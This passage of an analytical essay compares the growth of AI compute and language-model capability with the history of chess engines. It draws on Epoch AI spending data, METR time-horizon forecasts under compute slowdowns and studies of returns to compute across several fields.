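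The leading developers have increased their compute faster. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. The compute used by chess programs historically grew 38% a year, so it took more than four years to quadruple once. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Part of this growth came from taking a larger share of the world's AI chips, which cannot continue for long. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples. Within five years they would hold about 80%. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as chip production.

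Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant. Raw computing power may understate what the newer chips can do. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when computing power grew 2.6-fold.

### Can linear gains justify exponential costs?

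Thompson and colleagues argue that progress that depends on ever more compute becomes unaffordable. In all five fields they studied, including chess, performance rose by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in compute. Users could afford the next tenfold increase as long as chips were quickly getting cheaper. Once prices stop falling, each gain of the same size costs ten times as much as the one before.

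The arithmetic is daunting for AI. Epoch AI suggests that spending on AI chips and data centres might be $1 trillion in 2027, about 1% of the world's economic output. If chips keep improving by 30% a year, spending in 2030 would have to be:

| Yearly growth in compute bought | Spending growth needed | Spending in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | None | $1 trillion |
| 2.2 times | 1.7 times a year | $4.9 trillion |
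| 2.5 times | 1.9 times a year | $7.1 trillion |
| 4 times | 3.1 times a year | $29 trillion |

The spending in the last row is more than a quarter of today's world output. The true figure could be lower, because AI compute tripled in 2025 on a 70% rise in spending, which implies that compute per dollar improved by much more than 30%. At that rate, fourfold growth would still require nearly $12 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy, but it does not expect growth to halt. Even with flat budgets, as in the first row, the compute bought would grow 30% a year, not far below the rate in chess.

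Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for computing systems and data centres that Anthropic will use. Anthropic announced the plan behind them when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Google and the chip company Broadcom guaranteed much of the debt. Investors charged 5.75% interest on the largest guaranteed portion and 8.5% on a riskier, unguaranteed portion. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for the next year or two, but Anthropic still has to earn enough to make the lease payments, and borrowing doesn't reduce the cost of the next tenfold increase in compute.

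The affordability argument also depends on the unit of performance. In chess, ten times the compute goes with a fourfold increase in the odds implied by the expected score, which looks like a linear gain when stated as 242 Elo points. In the MMLU-Pro data, ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.2, which takes a model from 50% to 69%, or from 90% to 95%. Whether the second improvement is worth ten times the money depends on how serious mistakes are for the user, which ratings and percentages don't measure.

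The argument can also fail if cheaper methods replace some of the spending, as happened in chess. Nobody built a machine ten times as expensive as Deep Blue to gain the next 242 points, and within a decade better programs on ordinary PCs had made such a machine unnecessary. The same could happen with language models, unless the cheaper methods also need a great deal of compute.

### What slower compute growth does to a trend

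Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled that possibility. They used METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute and on the quality of methods, and methods improve through experiments that also use compute. In the long run:

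growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here γ is the effect of extra training compute on the horizon, and λ/β is the return to research, as in the Stockfish study. If compute grows half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast.

As an illustration, suppose the horizon doubles every seven months while compute grows fourfold a year and better methods save a factor of three a year. Going from tasks of one working day to tasks of one working month, or 21 days, takes 4.4 doublings. Now let compute growth drop to twofold a year:

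| Scenario | Doubling time | From a day to a month |
|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps growing fourfold | 7 months | 2.6 years |
| Compute slows, methods improve as before | 9.7 months | 3.6 years |
| Compute slows, methods slow in proportion | 14 months | 5.1 years |

The trend continues in every row, but someone who had extrapolated from the first row would spend years thinking that progress had stalled. Using OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, Whitfill and colleagues moved the forecast for when models can complete month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033. Their dates may be too late, since the horizon has at times doubled every four months. As a check, they compared models of different sizes within two families and found that the horizon rose with compute roughly as the theory predicts, though they do not consider this decisive.

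Chess resembled the middle row, since software gains held steady after processor improvements slowed. But Stockfish's developers ran their experiments on volunteers' computers and could test most ideas in very short games. An AI company runs its experiments on the same expensive chips it uses for training, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method that helps only at large scale may look unremarkable in a small test. So a compute slowdown would probably hurt research on language models more than the processor slowdown hurt research on chess engines.

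### Which skills resemble chess

Chess is a convenient target with a combination of features that few other skills share. Its rules never change, every game has an undisputed result, and engines can generate as many practice games as their developers can afford. It also has a ceiling, because no engine can do better than perfect play.

| Skill | Undisputed result | Unlimited practice | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
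| Chess | Yes | Yes | Perfect play |
| Mathematics with a proof checker | Yes, for validity | Largely | None known |
| Programming | Only as good as the tests | Largely | Only for a fixed set of tests |
| Most office work | Rarely | No | Unclear |

Mathematics is the language-model task most like chess. A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, so a model can make millions of attempts and learn from the valid ones without a human judge. The checker doesn't measure whether a theorem is interesting, but that matters for research, not for training. Mathematics also lacks the ceiling found in chess, where two perfect players would draw every game, because there are always harder theorems to prove. If progress in mathematics levels off, such a ceiling is unlikely to be the reason.

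Some evidence suggests that methods have advanced faster where answers are easy to check. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on a set of difficult mathematics problems, shared methods saved a factor of 11, compared with 7.5 in the original analysis. Epoch AI found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution. Some of that rise may be due to mathematicians disclosing AI use more often.

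Office work is much further from chess. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test that gave six models real tasks from the organisation's own staff. None met its standard for an employee, including the two that led its capability index. One employer's judgement at one moment can't show whether progress is slowing. It does suggest that models can score well on checkable problems and still be much less useful at work, where developers can't easily generate and mark a million practice assignments.

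The contest to train a small model quickly resembles chess because it has a clear score and fixed conditions. Gundlach expects it to reach a limit eventually, as tightly constrained tasks tend to do. When it does, the record times will flatten, even if people are still finding better ways to train large models.

### Fields that people chose to study

Chess is also a single case, and people study it partly because its engines succeeded. Grace warned that the six fields chosen for the 2013 report on algorithms might not represent software in general. Hobbyists are unlikely to maintain a rating list for forty years if the ratings never change, so a field that has been measured for a long time is more likely than most to have a long record of progress.

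How fast a field seems to improve depends on which system or measure one follows. Stockfish appears so often in this history because it won. Someone who followed only Crafty, whose software improved much more slowly, would have been more pessimistic about computer chess. The same was true in 2025 of anyone who judged language models only by OpenAI's pretraining loss.

Thompson and colleagues studied four other fields besides chess, with varied results:

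| Field | Gain from ten times the compute | Variation that compute explains | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo | 49% | 104 |
| Weather forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | Error falls by 0.30 to 0.36 °F | 73% to 94% | 18 to 22 |
| Protein structure | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Oil drilling (BP) | 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

Some of these rows rest on little data. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers on protein structure and found usable compute figures for only five models. They meant to study four oil companies but dropped two for lack of data and a third because its success rate kept jumping between 0 and 100%, leaving one.

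Forecasters underestimated machines at Go, as they had at chess. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. AlphaGo did it 19 years later. It used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue, but better search methods and neural networks also mattered, which may be why compute explains only half of the variation.

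Weather forecasting and oil exploration show two problems that chess engines never faced. The average error of a three-day temperature forecast fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. The error cannot fall below zero, so this linear improvement must eventually slow. In oil exploration, the task gets harder over time. As the easy wells ran out, BP's success rate would have fallen by 14 percentage points a year at a constant level of compute, so the company needed more compute to maintain the same rate. A language model that has already learned from the best available text may face a similar problem, while a chess engine can always play another game to learn from.

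Compute helped in all five fields. The sample includes no field in which researchers added a great deal of compute and gained little, so we can't use it or chess to estimate how often that happens.

### The case for and against chess as a guide

The best reason to compare language models with chess engines is that several of the same mechanisms appear in both fields. Better methods often save more compute at larger scales, developers train systems that need little compute to run on the output of systems that need more, and tests become worse at distinguishing the best systems as their scores near the maximum. In chess, we can follow these mechanisms over decades and see how they misled people at the time. This helps us judge whether a flat graph is good evidence of a limit, even if none of the numbers from chess apply to language models.

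The figures from chess transfer badly to language models. Elo gained per doubling of compute has no counterpart in office work, and chess programmers never needed a trillion dollars to continue a trend. Chess engines could keep improving despite slow hardware because experiments cost little and practice games cost nothing. For language model skills without those advantages, Stockfish's success is weak evidence that progress will continue.

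The comparison with chess could also mislead in the opposite direction, because language models already do some AI research, whereas a chess engine can't write a better chess engine. Tadepalli modelled whether this feedback could accelerate progress without any more compute or human researchers. That would require two measures of the return to research to both exceed one. The estimate is 3.45 for the range of research tasks that AI can do. For efficiency, it is 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress accelerated in 49% of simulations.

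Stockfish's comparable return on efficiency was 0.825, well within Tadepalli's range but on the other side of the threshold. Tadepalli's model also leaves out any possible limits from training compute, which would matter a great deal if most gains in method depend on scale. Naam doubts that the feedback can sustain itself and adds that better AI may be necessary just to keep up the present pace. The history of chess engines can't settle this disagreement, because people did the programming throughout.
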